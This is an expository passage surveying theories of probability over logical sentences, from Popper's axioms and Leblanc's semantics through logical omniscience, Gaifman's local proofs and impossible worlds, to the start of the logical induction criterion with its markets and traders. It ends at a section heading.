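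Popper also wanted to reason from conditions that have probability zero. The usual definition of the probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is P(A and B) divided by P(B), which is undefined when P(B) is 0. "Every toss of this fair coin lands heads" has probability 0, but given that sentence, toss 3 should certainly land heads. Popper thought that all universal laws of science had probability 0, so the usual definition would constantly fail in a theory of evidence. He therefore took P(A | B) as the basic notion. *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* names Popper and de Finetti as the first to do so formally, and traces the idea back to John Maynard Keynes in 1921.

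### Popper's axioms

In the axioms, "and" and "not" are just operations that make new sentences out of old ones. A *Popper function* gives every pair of sentences a real number P(A | B) such that, for all sentences A, B and C:

- Existence: the numbers are not all equal.
- Substitution: if P(A | C) = P(B | C) for every C, then P(D | A) = P(D | B) for every D.
- Reflexivity: P(A | A) = P(B | B).
- Monotony: P(A and B | C) ≤ P(A | C).
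- Multiplication: P(A and B | C) = P(A | B and C) × P(B | C).
- Complement: P(A | B) + P(not A | B) = P(B | B), unless every sentence has the same probability given B.

Popper first proves that P(A | A) is always 1 and that every other value lies between 0 and 1. We can then derive the law that the order of the two parts of an "and" makes no difference.

1. By multiplication, P(A and B | C) is P(B | C) times a number no greater than 1. So P(A and B | C) ≤ P(B | C). Together with monotony, this means that an "and" sentence is never more probable than either of its parts.
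2. The sentence "A and (B and C)" has probability 1 given itself. By step 1 its parts do too, so P(B | A and (B and C)) = 1.
3. By multiplication, P(B and A | B and C) = P(B | A and (B and C)) × P(A | B and C). The first factor is 1, which leaves P(A | B and C).
4. By multiplication again, P((B and A) and B | C) = P(B and A | B and C) × P(B | C). By step 3 this equals P(A | B and C) × P(B | C), which is P(A and B | C).
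5. By monotony, P((B and A) and B | C) ≤ P(B and A | C). So P(A and B | C) ≤ P(B and A | C). Swapping the letters gives the opposite inequality, and the two are equal.

Popper defines P(A) as the probability of A given a tautology, so replacing the condition C with a tautology gives P(A and B) = P(B and A). No step in the derivation assumes that "A and B" is equivalent to "B and A".

Longer derivations of the same kind yield all the laws of Boolean algebra, which govern "and", "or" and "not". Popper counts two sentences as equivalent when they have the same probability given every condition, and the substitution axiom lets one replace the other anywhere. Without that axiom, the order of sentences joined by "and" in the condition could still affect the probability. Popper describes a structure with three elements, 0, 1 and 2, that obeys the other five axioms, but where element 0 has probability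 0 given "1 and 2" and probability 1 given "2 and 1".

The exception in the complement axiom handles contradictions. Given "A and not A", both A and "not A" have probability 1, so without the exception the axiom would require 1 + 1 = 1. The exception therefore applies, and every sentence has probability 1 given a contradiction, just as a contradiction implies every sentence in ordinary logic.

Whiting (2014), in *Applying Popper's Probability*, argues that the system does not do what Popper designed it to do. The test case comes from the philosopher Alan Hájek. Suppose someone picks a point at random on a sphere, and we learn that it is on the equator. The probability that it is in the western half should be 1/2, even though the equator has no area and so has probability 0. Whiting takes Popper to want every sentence to have probability 1 given any condition of probability 0, and adds this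 as an axiom. Given that the point is on the equator, it then has probability 1 of being in the west, probability 1 of being in the east and probability 1 of not being on the equator.

The added axiom causes this absurdity, and Popper's own examples violate that axiom. One of them has an element that Popper reads as a universal law. The law has probability 0, yet its negation also has probability 0 given the law. Popper's axioms therefore allow the answer 1/2 for the equator, although they don't imply it.

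### Entailment without truth

Stalnaker (1970), in *Probability and Conditionals*, used a probability function as a standalone semantics for propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Hugues Leblanc spent years developing such semantics. The version in Leblanc and Morgan (1984), *Probability Functions and Their Assumption Sets*, starts from the *assumptions* of a Popper function P, which are the sentences A such that P(A | B) = 1 for every B. Being an assumption is stronger than having probability 1. For a fair coin tossed endlessly, "some toss lands heads" has probability 1, but its probability falls to 0 given "every toss lands tails", so it need not be an assumption.

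On this account, premises *entail* A when every Popper function that has all the premises among its assumptions also has A among them. This definition uses neither truth nor proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives a simpler version, in which A must have probability 1 whenever all the premises do. But its rules for probability assign 1 to every tautology, so they use logic to define the functions that then define entailment, a circularity that Popper's axioms avoid.

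For a simple case, take the premises A and "A implies B", where "A implies B" means "not (A and not B)". Suppose both are assumptions of P, and let C be any condition to which the exception in the complement axiom doesn't apply. Then P(A | C) = 1 and P(A and not B | C) = 0. Since P(A and B | C) + P(A and not B | C) = P(A | C), it follows that P(A and B | C) = 1. B is at least as probable as "A and B", so P(B | C) = 1 too. Where the exception applies, B has probability 1 anyway. So the two premises entail B, as they should.

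Leblanc proved that, in propositional logic, premises entail in this sense every sentence provable from them (soundness), and every sentence they entail is provable from them (completeness). Leblanc and Morgan's argument for completeness resembles Henkin's construction of a model out of symbols. If A isn't provable from some premises, adding "not A" to them gives a consistent set S. To find P(X | B) for any X and B, we add B to S. If the result is consistent, we go down a fixed list of all sentences and extend the set until it decides every one of them. P(X | B) is then 1 if X is in the extended set and 0 if it isn't. If adding B to S causes an inconsistency, P(X | B) is 1 for every X. This defines a Popper function that has all the premises among its assumptions but gives A probability 0, so the premises don't entail A.

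Every function in that argument takes only the values 1 and 0. Given a tautology, such a function behaves exactly like one row of a truth table. Propositional logic had little semantics to remove, since a row of a truth table marks "snow is white" as true or false without any account of snow. The objection that these functions reintroduce truth therefore has little force for propositional logic.

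### Field's two parts of meaning

The philosopher Hartry Field used such functions in "Logic, Meaning, and Conceptual Role" (1977) to describe part of what sentences mean. The *conceptual role* of a sentence is its place in a person's thinking, including what counts as evidence for it and what it supports. Field represented it by the person's conditional degrees of belief. Two sentences have the same role for someone when they have the same probability given every other sentence, which is also Popper's test for equivalence.

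This distinguishes some sentences that have the same reference. "The morning star is a planet" and "the evening star is a planet" are both about Venus, but they have different roles for an astronomer who doesn't know that. A report that the evening star is really a distant lamp lowers the astronomer's probability for the second sentence much more than for the first.

Probabilities can also determine the role of logical words such as "and" and "not". Anyone whose degrees of belief obey Popper's axioms treats these words classically, and we can define entailment by quantifying over all such people. Logic alone therefore doesn't require a notion of truth. Field still wanted truth and reference for other reasons.

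One reason is that the test for sameness of role compares two sentences within one person's beliefs, not across people. Two people almost never have the same degrees of belief, and Field saw no clear sense in which one person's sentence could have the same role as another's. We can, however, ask whether both people's words refer to Venus.

Another reason is that a pattern of belief leaves out the connection between words and things. Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes, which people there call "water", is chemically different. Before anyone knows chemistry, a person on Earth and a twin on the other planet could have identical degrees of belief involving the word "water" and still be talking about different liquids. Field concluded that meaning has two components, conceptual role and reference, and that truth conditions depend on reference. Even Block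 (1986), who defends conceptual-role theories, puts explaining how meaning relates to reference and truth first on his list of what such a theory must do.

The conceptual role of an unproved sentence of arithmetic includes how much each calculation or partial proof would raise its probability. Whether the sentence is true of the ordinary numbers belongs to the other component of its meaning.

### Reading "for all" through names

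Popper's axioms have no rule for quantifiers. To add one, probabilistic semantics takes a list of the names in the language, t₁, t₂, t₃, ..., and requires that

P(everything has F | B) = the limit, as n grows, of P(F(t₁) and ... and F(tₙ) | B)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Leblanc and Bas van Fraassen with extending probabilistic semantics to first-order logic, and Leblanc and Roeper (1999) later covered the subject in a book. If infinitely many names are available, a sentence is provable in first-order logic exactly when it is an assumption of every function that obeys Popper's axioms and this clause.

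Popper also treated a universal law as an infinite conjunction of single cases. He argued that if each case has a probability below 1, the product over infinitely many cases is 0, so every law has probability 0. Whiting points out that such a product need not be 0. For example, if the factors are 1 − 1/n² for n = 2, 3, 4 and so on (3/4, 8/9, 15/16, ...), the product is 1/2.

The clause makes entailment go further than proof when the premises use up all the names. Suppose the premises are F(t₁), F(t₂), F(t₃) and so on through the whole list of names. They don't prove that everything has F, because any proof uses only finitely many of them. But by the clause, a function that assumes every premise must also assume that everything has F. The usual repair is to allow new names to be added to the language. If we add a new name d, some function assumes all the premises and gives F(d) probability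 0.

The same gap matters for beliefs about particular things. Suppose a language has names for Mercury, Venus and Earth but for no other planet. Each of the three takes less than 400 days to go round the sun, so under the clause, someone sure of these facts must be sure that every planet does. But Mars takes 687 days. The clause gives "for all" its ordinary meaning only if every object has a name, and to check that, we have to know what objects there are. No list can name all the real numbers, because there are more of them than names on any list. Missing names aren't a problem in logic, because Henkin's method gives every consistent set of sentences a model in which each object has a name, once the language has enough spare names, but a person with beliefs about the planets or the real numbers can't choose the objects in that way.

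Choosing which names to admit has the same effect as choosing which models to admit, as arithmetic shows. The numerals 0, S0, SS0, ... name every ordinary number. If they are the only names, the clause is the Gaifman condition, which makes anyone certain of PA's axioms certain of every truth about the standard model. If the language also has a name c that names none of the ordinary numbers, a reasoner can obey the clause and still doubt PA's consistency by giving positive probability to "c codes a proof in PA of 0 = 1".

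Popper's appendices contain a limit condition that needs no list of names. It counts one sentence as at least as strong as another if it is no more probable under any condition. Suppose each sentence in a sequence is at least as strong as the one before. If there is a weakest sentence that is at least as strong as all of them, its probability must be the limit of theirs. For example, PA proves every sentence of the form "none of 0, 1, ..., n codes a proof of 0 = 1". For a reasoner who assumes PA, the weakest sentence at least as strong as all of these is therefore also a theorem. The condition gives that theorem probability 1 but does not constrain the probability that PA is consistent. It avoids semantics only because it does not connect "for all numbers" with the individual numbers.

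### Certainty about every consequence

Leblanc and Morgan prove that, in propositional logic, a set of sentences is the set of assumptions of some Popper function exactly when it is consistent and contains every sentence provable from it. So if a Popper function's assumptions include some axioms, it cannot give a theorem of those axioms a probability below 1. Leblanc considered this correct because "to be rational is to be alert to logical implications".

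Even the probability functions with the fewest assumptions require logical omniscience, because they give every tautology probability 1. A formula with 100 different letters has a truth table of 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 10³⁰, and if it is true in every row, every Popper function gives it probability 1. With the clause for quantifiers added, a reasoner who assumes PA's axioms must again give the claim about the googolth digit of pi a probability of 1 or 0.

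A reasoner who obeys Popper's axioms must also obey everything that follows from them, whether or not anyone has worked it out. This makes the axioms more demanding than they look, since each one involves only a few sentences at a time. For example, Popper reaches P(A and B | C) = P(B and A | C) only at line 40 of the derivations, but a reasoner who violates it breaks the axioms even if they have never seen those lines.

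## Reasoners who do not see every consequence

A reasoner who gives the googolth digit of pi a one-in-ten chance of being 7 violates every set of rules described so far, including Popper's. To allow for such a reasoner, a theory has to assign probabilities to sentences as strings of symbols, and let two sentences differ in probability even when they are provably equivalent. The hard part is defining what still counts as a mistake, so that the theory rules out thinking "A and B" more likely than A but allows uncertainty about a distant digit.

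Some philosophers defend logical omniscience. Smithies (2015), in *Ideal rationality and logical omniscience*, argues that ideal rationality requires it, and that our everyday judgments about who is rational support this view. Another response is that people sometimes seem ignorant of a necessary truth when they really don't know what a sentence means. Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of someone who doesn't know the word "dodecahedron" and so says "I don't know if a dodecahedron has 12 faces". This explanation is harder to apply to the googolth digit of pi, because a person can understand the definition of pi and every word of the question without knowing the answer.

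Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, keep ordinary possible worlds but add a record of which topics a person grasps. They adapt Robert Stalnaker's example of William III of England, who had no concept of nuclear war. The king could consider the claim that England can avoid war with France, but not the logically equivalent claim that England can avoid war with France and either can or can't avoid nuclear war with France. In their logic, though, someone who grasps every topic in a tautology can't be ignorant of it. Mathematicians usually know what their conjectures are about, so modelling their uncertainty requires a different approach.

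### Coherence over what has been worked out

In the Dutch book argument, a loss is certain if it occurs in every possible world, so whether a loss is certain depends on which worlds we count. In "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability" (1967), Ian Hacking proposed counting the worlds that are *personally possible*, roughly those that the person has not yet ruled out. If someone has not computed the googolth digit of pi, each of its ten values holds in some personally possible world. Suppose they pay ten cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is 7. They lose ten cents if the digit has any of the other nine values and gain ninety cents if it is 7, so a loss is not certain.

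Pettigrew's *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (2020) develops this into a full theory. In this theory, a world makes each sentence the person has an opinion about either true or false, but it need not respect the sentences' logical form. A theorem of de Finetti's then implies that probabilities avoid a sure loss exactly when they are weighted averages of the truth values (1 for true, 0 for false) in the personally possible worlds.

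Suppose someone has opinions about three sentences A, B and C, where C is the sentence "A or B", but the person hasn't yet noticed this. All eight ways of making the three sentences true or false are then personally possible, so any three probabilities are allowed, even 0.9 for A and 0.1 for C. Once the person notices that C is "A or B", only four of the eight remain possible. The probability of C must then be at least as high as that of A and that of B, and no higher than their sum. If the person later learns that A and B can't both be true, another possibility is ruled out and the probability of C must equal the sum. The person's probabilities therefore come to obey the familiar rules one at a time, as the person learns the logical facts behind them.

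The same change of worlds weakens a second argument for coherence, based on accuracy, which says that a set of probabilities is faulty if another set would be closer to the truth in every world. If the googolth digit is not a 7, a probability of 0 is closer to the truth than 1/10 in every logically possible world, but not in the personally possible world where the digit is a 7.

Pettigrew also asks how the remaining probabilities should change when a person rules out some worlds. Suppose the person knows that C is "A or B" and gives A probability 1/4, B probability 2/3 and C probability 3/4. Only one set of weights on the worlds gives these probabilities: 2/12 on the world where both A and B are true, 1/12 on A alone, 6/12 on B alone and 3/12 on neither. If the person then learns from a truth table that A and B are not both true, they drop the first world and rescale the other weights to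 add to 1. A then has probability 1/10, B 6/10 and C 7/10.

This rule is less definite when the person has not assigned probabilities to the worlds themselves. For example, at the stage with eight worlds, A, B and C might each have probability 1/2. These probabilities fit either equal weights on all eight worlds or a weight of 1/2 on "all three true" and 1/2 on "all three false". When the person discovers that C is "A or B", Pettigrew's rule permits the probability of C either to rise to 3/4, as the first set of weights implies, or to stay at 1/2, as the second implies.

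### Implications that a reasoner can learn

Daniel Garber made a different proposal in response to a puzzle about scientific evidence. In 1915 Einstein argued for a new theory of gravity by showing that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for more than half a century. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that Bayes' theorem seems unable to explain why this helped, because conditioning on evidence that already has probability 1 changes nothing. In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, Garber replies that Einstein became more confident because he discovered that the theory implied the old evidence. A logically omniscient reasoner could not make this discovery, because it would already know everything the theory implied.

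Write H for a hypothesis and D for the known data. Garber adds the sentence "H implies D" to the reasoner's language as a new atomic sentence, which the probability function treats as a single letter with no internal structure. It can then have any probability, and the reasoner can condition on it like any other piece of news. To make the letter behave like an implication, Garber imposes one more condition for all sentences A and B of the original language:

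P(A and B and "A implies B") = P(A and "A implies B")

Under this condition, a reasoner gives probability 0 to the case where A is true and implies B but B is false. Garber proves that the reasoner can still be unsure of every implication except those from a tautology to a contradiction, which must have probability 0.

The following numbers are Garber's. D already has probability 1, so only four cases matter.

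| | "H implies D" is true | "H implies D" is false |
|---|---|---|
| H is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| H is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

H starts with a probability of 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. When the reasoner learns that H implies D, only the first column remains, and the probability of H rises to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75.

Garber's theorem shows that such a rise can happen, but not that it must. If we change the four entries to 0.1 and 0.3 in the top row and 0.3 and 0.3 in the bottom row, the probability of H again starts at 0.4 and the extra condition still holds, but learning the implication lowers it to 0.25. Garber leaves it to historians to check whether scientists had probabilities that would produce a rise. Howson rejects the approach in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, arguing that it has serious internal difficulties and can't solve the problem of old evidence.

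For logical uncertainty, the main limit of Garber's proposal is that it keeps so much omniscience. Garber thinks of a probability function as a hand-held calculator for one problem, into which a scientist enters only the sentences that matter there. The scientist can enter the claim about the googolth digit as a single letter and give it probability 1/10. But the reasoner must still be certain of every tautology built from the letters, however long. The result can be odd, because if B follows from A by truth tables alone, the reasoner must be certain that A is not true while B is false, but may still be unsure of the sentence "A implies B". Garber's explanation is that being sure a sentence is true differs from being sure it is a truth of logic.

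### A finite stock of sentences

Gaifman relaxed this remaining demand in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004). His account starts with a finite set of sentences available to the reasoner. A *local proof* is a proof whose every line belongs to this set. Probabilities need to be coherent only within the set, and coherence is defined by local proofs instead of proofs in general.

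In outline, an available sentence has probability 1 if it has a local proof. If A and "not A" are both available, their probabilities add up to 1. If a local proof shows that A implies B, then A can't be more probable than B, and if another shows that B implies A, they have the same probability. We can therefore group the sentences that local proofs show to be equivalent. The groups combine under "and", "or" and "not" to form a small Boolean algebra, the *local algebra*, and the reasoner's probabilities are ordinary probabilities on it. A long tautology need not have probability 1 unless the lines of some proof of it are available.

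Suppose a reasoner wonders whether 10,007 is prime and has six sentences available. The number 10,006! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 10,006.

| Available sentence | Probability |
|---|---|
| 10,007 = (2 × 5,003) + 1 | 1 |
| 10,007 is odd | 1 |
| 10,007 is prime | 0.22 |
| 10,007 is not prime | 0.78 |
| 10,007 divides 10,006! + 1 | 0.0001 |
| 10,007 does not divide 10,006! + 1 | 0.9999 |

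The reasoner checks the first line by calculation, and the second follows from it. The 0.22 is the 1/ln N estimate for primes, doubled because 10,007 is odd. The 0.0001 is a cruder estimate. Dividing 10,006! + 1 by 10,007 could leave any of 10,007 remainders, and the sentence is true only if the remainder is 0.

The two sentences are equivalent, because by Wilson's theorem a number n greater than 1 is prime exactly when it divides (n − 1)! + 1. Both are true, since 10,007 is prime, so a reasoner who had to respect every proof would give both probability 1. But the set doesn't contain the lines of a proof of Wilson's theorem, so a reasoner bound only by the local rules can give one sentence 2,000 times the probability of the other.

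When the available set grows, the reasoner extends the probabilities to the new sentences and conditions on what the new local proofs establish. Suppose the reasoner studies a proof of Wilson's theorem and learns that the two sentences are either both true or both false. The first case had a probability of at most 0.0001 and the second had about 0.78, so conditioning lowers the probability of "10,007 is prime" from 0.22 to at most about 1 in 7,800. But 10,007 is prime, so the reasoner has become almost certain of a falsehood while following the rules.

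The mistake was the figure of 0.0001, which treated a remainder as a random draw. A mathematician who learned Wilson's theorem would probably throw out that figure and keep the 0.22. Local coherence gives no reason to prefer either figure.

Gaifman's historical example is Marin Mersenne, who in 1644 wrongly included 2⁶⁷ − 1 in a list of primes. In 1903 Frank Nelson Cole showed that it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Because arithmetic refutes Mersenne's belief, the two together imply every sentence, so on the standard theory the belief should have undermined all his other beliefs about numbers. It didn't, because Mersenne knew hardly any deductions that connected it to them. Gaifman compares it to a false belief about a faraway island. Restricting coherence to local proofs allows for this kind of isolation. As mathematicians find more connections, they become able to derive the contradiction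 and have to give up the belief.

Gaifman also discusses probabilistic primality tests, which give a more practical reason for wanting probabilities of arithmetical sentences. The best-known test, due to Gary Miller and Michael Rabin, checks a number n using a smaller number picked at random. A prime always passes. If n is odd and not prime, at least three quarters of the possible picks show that it is not prime, so it passes ten independent rounds with probability at most 1/4¹⁰, about one in a million.

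That figure is a probability over the random picks. To get a probability that n is prime, we also need a starting probability. For an odd number near a googol, it is about 1 in 115, or odds of 114 to 1 against. Ten passes multiply the odds in favour by at least 4¹⁰, raising them to at least about 9,200 to 1. People who rely on such tests act on conclusions like this every day, even though n was either prime or not before the picks were made and a coherent reasoner would already have known which.

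### Impossible worlds and the dilemma about them

A personally possible world may be logically impossible. Pettigrew mentions a world where the axioms of arithmetic are true but there are only finitely many primes. Philosophers call these *impossible worlds*. In a theory of belief, they represent contradictions that the reasoner hasn't noticed, but deciding which ones to admit is difficult.

Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, complain that some proposals replace omniscience with another idealization, while others give up logical competence entirely. Admitting every impossible world gives up logical competence, because any probabilities are then coherent, even for a sentence and its negation, as the earlier example with eight worlds showed.

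The natural response is to exclude worlds with obvious contradictions and require each world to contain whatever follows by an easy step from what it already contains, but this makes the reasoner omniscient again, because long proofs consist of easy steps. *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* points out that some systems of rules allow only simple steps but can still derive every consequence in first-order logic. If a proof has a thousand lines, a world that contains the axioms must contain the first new line, then the next, and so on to the theorem at the end. A world that contains the axioms and a refutable sentence must therefore also contain an obvious contradiction, so we exclude it, which leaves only the logically possible worlds.

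Gaifman's approach avoids this because the set of available sentences is finite and fixed for the moment. A step whose conclusion lies outside the set imposes no requirement. The approach's weakness is that somebody has to choose the set, and people rarely have a list of the sentences their reasoning may use. Logical induction instead admits worlds that respect "not", "and" and "or" but may be wrong about quantifiers.

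Pettigrew declines to draw a general line between obvious and subtle contradictions. Which worlds are possible depends on what a particular person has ruled out, and whether that person should have ruled out more depends on the effort required. Suppose a friend offers you $10 for saying correctly whether some digit of pi is odd or even, and you think the two equally likely. Guessing is worth $5 on average, while computing the digit first would guarantee $10. You should compute it if you would do the work for less than $5, and otherwise you are right to guess. I. J. Good's theorem about the value of information generalizes this calculation. It explains why a logic teacher who doubts a simple tautology deserves criticism but a student who has just met truth tables may not. Pettigrew can also use it to justify demanding omniscience from an ideal reasoner, for whom thinking takes no effort.

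Sinan Dogramaci objects that a rule of this kind looks empty, because for any sentence there could be somebody who has not ruled out doubting it. Pettigrew answers that the rule still constrains each person. Someone who has proved a tautology many times has ruled out the worlds where it is false, and would be irrational to give it probability one half.

A harder objection is that the same problem arises again for personal possibility. A sentence might be true in all the worlds a person has left without the person realising it. Pettigrew says this can't happen, because ruling out the worlds where a sentence is false means having done the reasoning that rules them out. That is doubtful when the person rules out worlds in several separate steps. Suppose a player reads the clues of a sudoku with a unique solution and understands each rule. If learning each clue and rule removes the worlds that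 violate it, only the solved grid is left. Under Pettigrew's rule, the player must then be certain about every square before filling in any. To avoid this, we would have to say that the player has learned the clues and rules without ruling out every world that conflicts with them, but then the theory no longer specifies which worlds are removed by learning a sentence.

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, represent one state of mind by a family of probability functions, each for use in a different kind of choice. This fits the way a person can type a password without being able to say what its sixth character is. Dogramaci (2018), in *Rational Credence Through Reasoning*, focuses on how a person arrived at their probabilities rather than on which probabilities they have at a given moment. On this view, a probability for a logical truth is rational if it comes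 from reasoning that follows good rules. This allows criticism of careless thinking without demanding instant certainty, but the view then depends entirely on an account of which rules are good.

### Is doubt about pi the usual kind of uncertainty?

Savage noticed that anyone who bets on a remote digit of pi must compute the digit to comply fully with the theory of personal probability, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane took up this challenge in "What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?" (2012). In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (2019), they restate it as a question about how to represent uncertainty so that one can learn just by thinking or computing.

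De Finetti's standard does not treat doubt about a digit of pi as ordinary uncertainty. In his betting game, a person names a fair price for a quantity and must buy or sell at that price. When the quantity is a mathematical constant, such as this digit, the only price that avoids a sure loss is its actual value.

Seidenfeld and colleagues describe two existing ways to meet the challenge. The first, which is broadly what Garber and Gaifman do, is to loosen the requirement that the set of sentences with probabilities be closed under logical operations. The second uses Good's "Statistician's Stooge", an assistant who looks at the evidence and passes on only part of it. If the assistant sees a particular number near a googol and tells the statistician only its approximate size and that it is odd, the statistician can coherently give it a 1 in 115 chance of being prime. But this breaks the rule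 that one should use all the evidence one has, because the statistician could have seen the number and chose not to look.

They suggest accepting the incoherence and measuring it. The *rate of incoherence* compares the loss that an opponent can guarantee with the size of the bets. Suppose a reasoner will buy or sell a $1 ticket on the googolth digit being 7 for ten cents. If the digit isn't 7, an opponent who sells the reasoner a ticket guarantees the reasoner a loss of ten cents, or 10% of the ticket's face value. If it is 7, an opponent who buys a ticket guarantees the reasoner a loss of 90%. The rate therefore distinguishes slightly incoherent reasoners from very incoherent ones. But in this case the reasoner can't calculate the rate without knowing the digit.

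### Beliefs spread over Hintikka's normal forms

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka found a way to list possibilities for sentences with quantifiers without first deciding which are consistent. In *On Learning to Prove*, Huang (2019) uses the list to represent a reasoner's beliefs about mathematics, with the aim of training a program to find proofs.

An example is the sentence "every individual has an individual smaller than it", in a language whose only relation is "x is less than y". There may be infinitely many individuals, but we can list the *kinds* of individual that the language can describe. To describe a first individual fully at this level, we say whether it is less than itself and which kinds of second individual exist alongside it. A second individual may or may not be less than the first, greater than the first, and less than itself, so there are eight kinds. Any combination of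 the eight may exist, which gives 2 × 2⁸ = 512 kinds of first individual.

A complete possibility then specifies which of the 512 kinds exist, so there are 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, such possibilities. Any sentence of this language with at most two nested quantifiers is equivalent to a list of these possibilities joined by "or", called its *distributive normal form*.

Some of the possibilities are contradictory. For example, a possibility might require that some individual is larger than another, but also that no individual is smaller than another. That contradiction is easy to see, but others become apparent only when we describe the possibility in more detail, with more nested quantifiers. No program can determine in general which possibilities are consistent.

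Huang distributes the reasoner's probability over all the possibilities, and divides each one's share among its more detailed versions. When the reasoner finds a contradiction in one, its probability moves to others. Until then, equivalent sentences may have different probabilities, and even a theorem of pure logic may have a probability below 1. The theorem holds in every consistent possibility, but its normal form may leave out some contradictory ones that still have positive probability. Huang points out that requiring equal probabilities for equivalent sentences would be circular, since we would need a theorem prover to assign the probabilities that are supposed to guide the theorem prover.

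Coherence now requires only that the shares add up and that the beliefs meet a condition Huang calls being *reasonable*. Roughly, a reasoner must not give probability 0 to a possibility it has been unable to refute. Huang describes a game in which two players take turns checking whether possibilities are consistent, and shows that reasonable beliefs learned from the game would yield a prover that never proves a falsehood. The scheme is a thought experiment, as Huang says. Two nested quantifiers and one relation already produce more possibilities than a computer could list, and each further quantifier makes the number vastly larger.

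A reasonable person can also start with any positive probabilities that add up correctly. Huang hopes that practice at the game would improve these starting probabilities. In Hacking's and Pettigrew's theories, someone who has not computed the googolth digit may give each of the ten values a probability of 10%, or give 7 a probability of 90% and share the rest among the others. Both assignments are coherent over the same ten worlds, and neither results from overlooking a proof. These theories explain how a reasoner can be unsure of the digit, but they don't explain why ninety cents would be a bad price for the ticket.

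## The logical induction criterion

Ninety cents is a bad price for a ticket that pays $1 if the googolth digit of pi is a 7, but a single ticket doesn't show this well, since the digit may turn out to be a 7. The problem is clearer over many bets. If a reasoner offers ninety cents for such a ticket on each of the first 1,000 digits, someone who knows none of the digits can sell it all the tickets, collect $900, and pay back only about $100, because roughly a tenth of those digits are 7s. Logical induction therefore judges a reasoner's probabilities as a whole sequence, which fails if some fast betting strategy could keep making money from it without limit and passes otherwise.

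### Prices, proofs and worlds

Garrabrant and colleagues divide time into days. On day n the reasoner states a *price* Pₙ(A) between 0 and 1 for every sentence A. If Pₙ(A) is 0.75, the reasoner will buy or sell shares in A for 75 cents each, where a share is worth $1 if A is true and nothing if A is false. They call the whole sequence of prices a *market* and require that a program can compute it. They require nothing else, so the prices of A and "not A" on a given day may add up to 1.3.

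Garrabrant and colleagues compare a market to a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. The spreadsheet separates what the reasoner has worked out from what it could work out. Most people know at once that 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count before they can say whether a sum of fifteen 1s is even. Until they have counted, their entry for that sentence in that day's column may be any number.

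The reasoner also receives proved sentences from outside, through a *deductive process*. This is a computable procedure that publishes a finite list of sentences each day, adding to the list but never removing anything. Dₙ is the list on day n. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

A *world* assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is *propositionally consistent* if it treats "not", "and" and "or" correctly, so if A is true, then "not A" is false and "A or B" is true. A sentence that begins with "there is" counts as a single unit, whatever follows, and so does an equation such as 1 + 1 = 2. "For every x, F(x)" is shorthand for "it is not the case that there is an x without F", so it is the negation of a unit. Every sentence is therefore built from units, and a propositionally consistent world can make each unit true or false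 independently of the others.

A propositionally consistent world can make S0 + S0 = SS0 true and "there is an x with x + x = SS0" false, even though the first sentence gives an example of the second. Such a world is ruled out only when the deductive process publishes "if S0 + S0 = SS0, then there is an x with x + x = SS0". That sentence is an instance of a quantifier axiom of first-order logic, and Garrabrant and colleagues require the process to publish these axioms along with those of arithmetic. Proofs then need only one rule, which derives B from A and "A implies B", and every propositionally consistent world that makes both of those true also makes B true.

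A world is *plausible* on day n if it is propositionally consistent and makes every sentence in Dₙ true. As the process publishes more sentences, fewer worlds remain plausible. If the process eventually covers all of PA, the worlds that stay plausible forever are exactly the completions of PA. On any particular day, many plausible worlds still contradict PA in ways that Dₙ doesn't rule out. Earlier theories of impossible worlds had a problem because chains of easy steps led from the axioms to every theorem. This definition avoids that problem because the axioms arrive only a few at a time.

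### Traders and what they are worth

A *trader* is a strategy that produces an order for each day, such as "buy 3 shares of A and sell 2 shares of B". The numbers of shares can depend on all prices up to and including that day's. A trader is *efficiently computable* if a program can write out its strategy for each day n in at most p(n) steps, where p is a fixed polynomial. If p(n) = n², for example, the program has 100 steps on day 10 and a million on day 1,000.

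A trader can make money without predicting whether a sentence is true. In one of Garrabrant and colleagues' examples, a trader compares the prices of A and "not not A". If A costs 60 cents and "not not A" costs 64 cents, the trader buys 0.04 shares of A for 2.4 cents and sells 0.04 shares of "not not A" for 2.56 cents. The two sentences have the same truth value in every propositionally consistent world, so the payoffs cancel out and the trader keeps the difference of 0.16 cents.

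A trader's *net worth* in a world is its cash plus the value of its shares in that world, with each share it has sold counted as a debt. In an example also from Garrabrant and colleagues, a trader starts with nothing and buys 4 shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents each. It also sells 3 shares of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents each and 1 share of Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) at 98 cents. The whole order costs 3.60 − 0.15 − 0.98 = $2.47. There are four kinds of world to consider.

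| 1 + 1 = 2 | Goldbach's conjecture | Value of the shares | Net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 4 − 1 = $3 | $0.53 |
| true | false | $4 | $1.53 |
| false | true | −3 − 1 = −$4 | −$6.47 |
| false | false | −$3 | −$5.47 |

Before the deductive process publishes "1 + 1 = 2", all four rows are plausible, and the trader might be down by $6.47. Afterward, only the first two rows remain plausible, and the trader is ahead in both.

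A trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, taken across all days and all worlds plausible on each day, has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount, while its possible gains have no limit.

### Two ways to exploit a market

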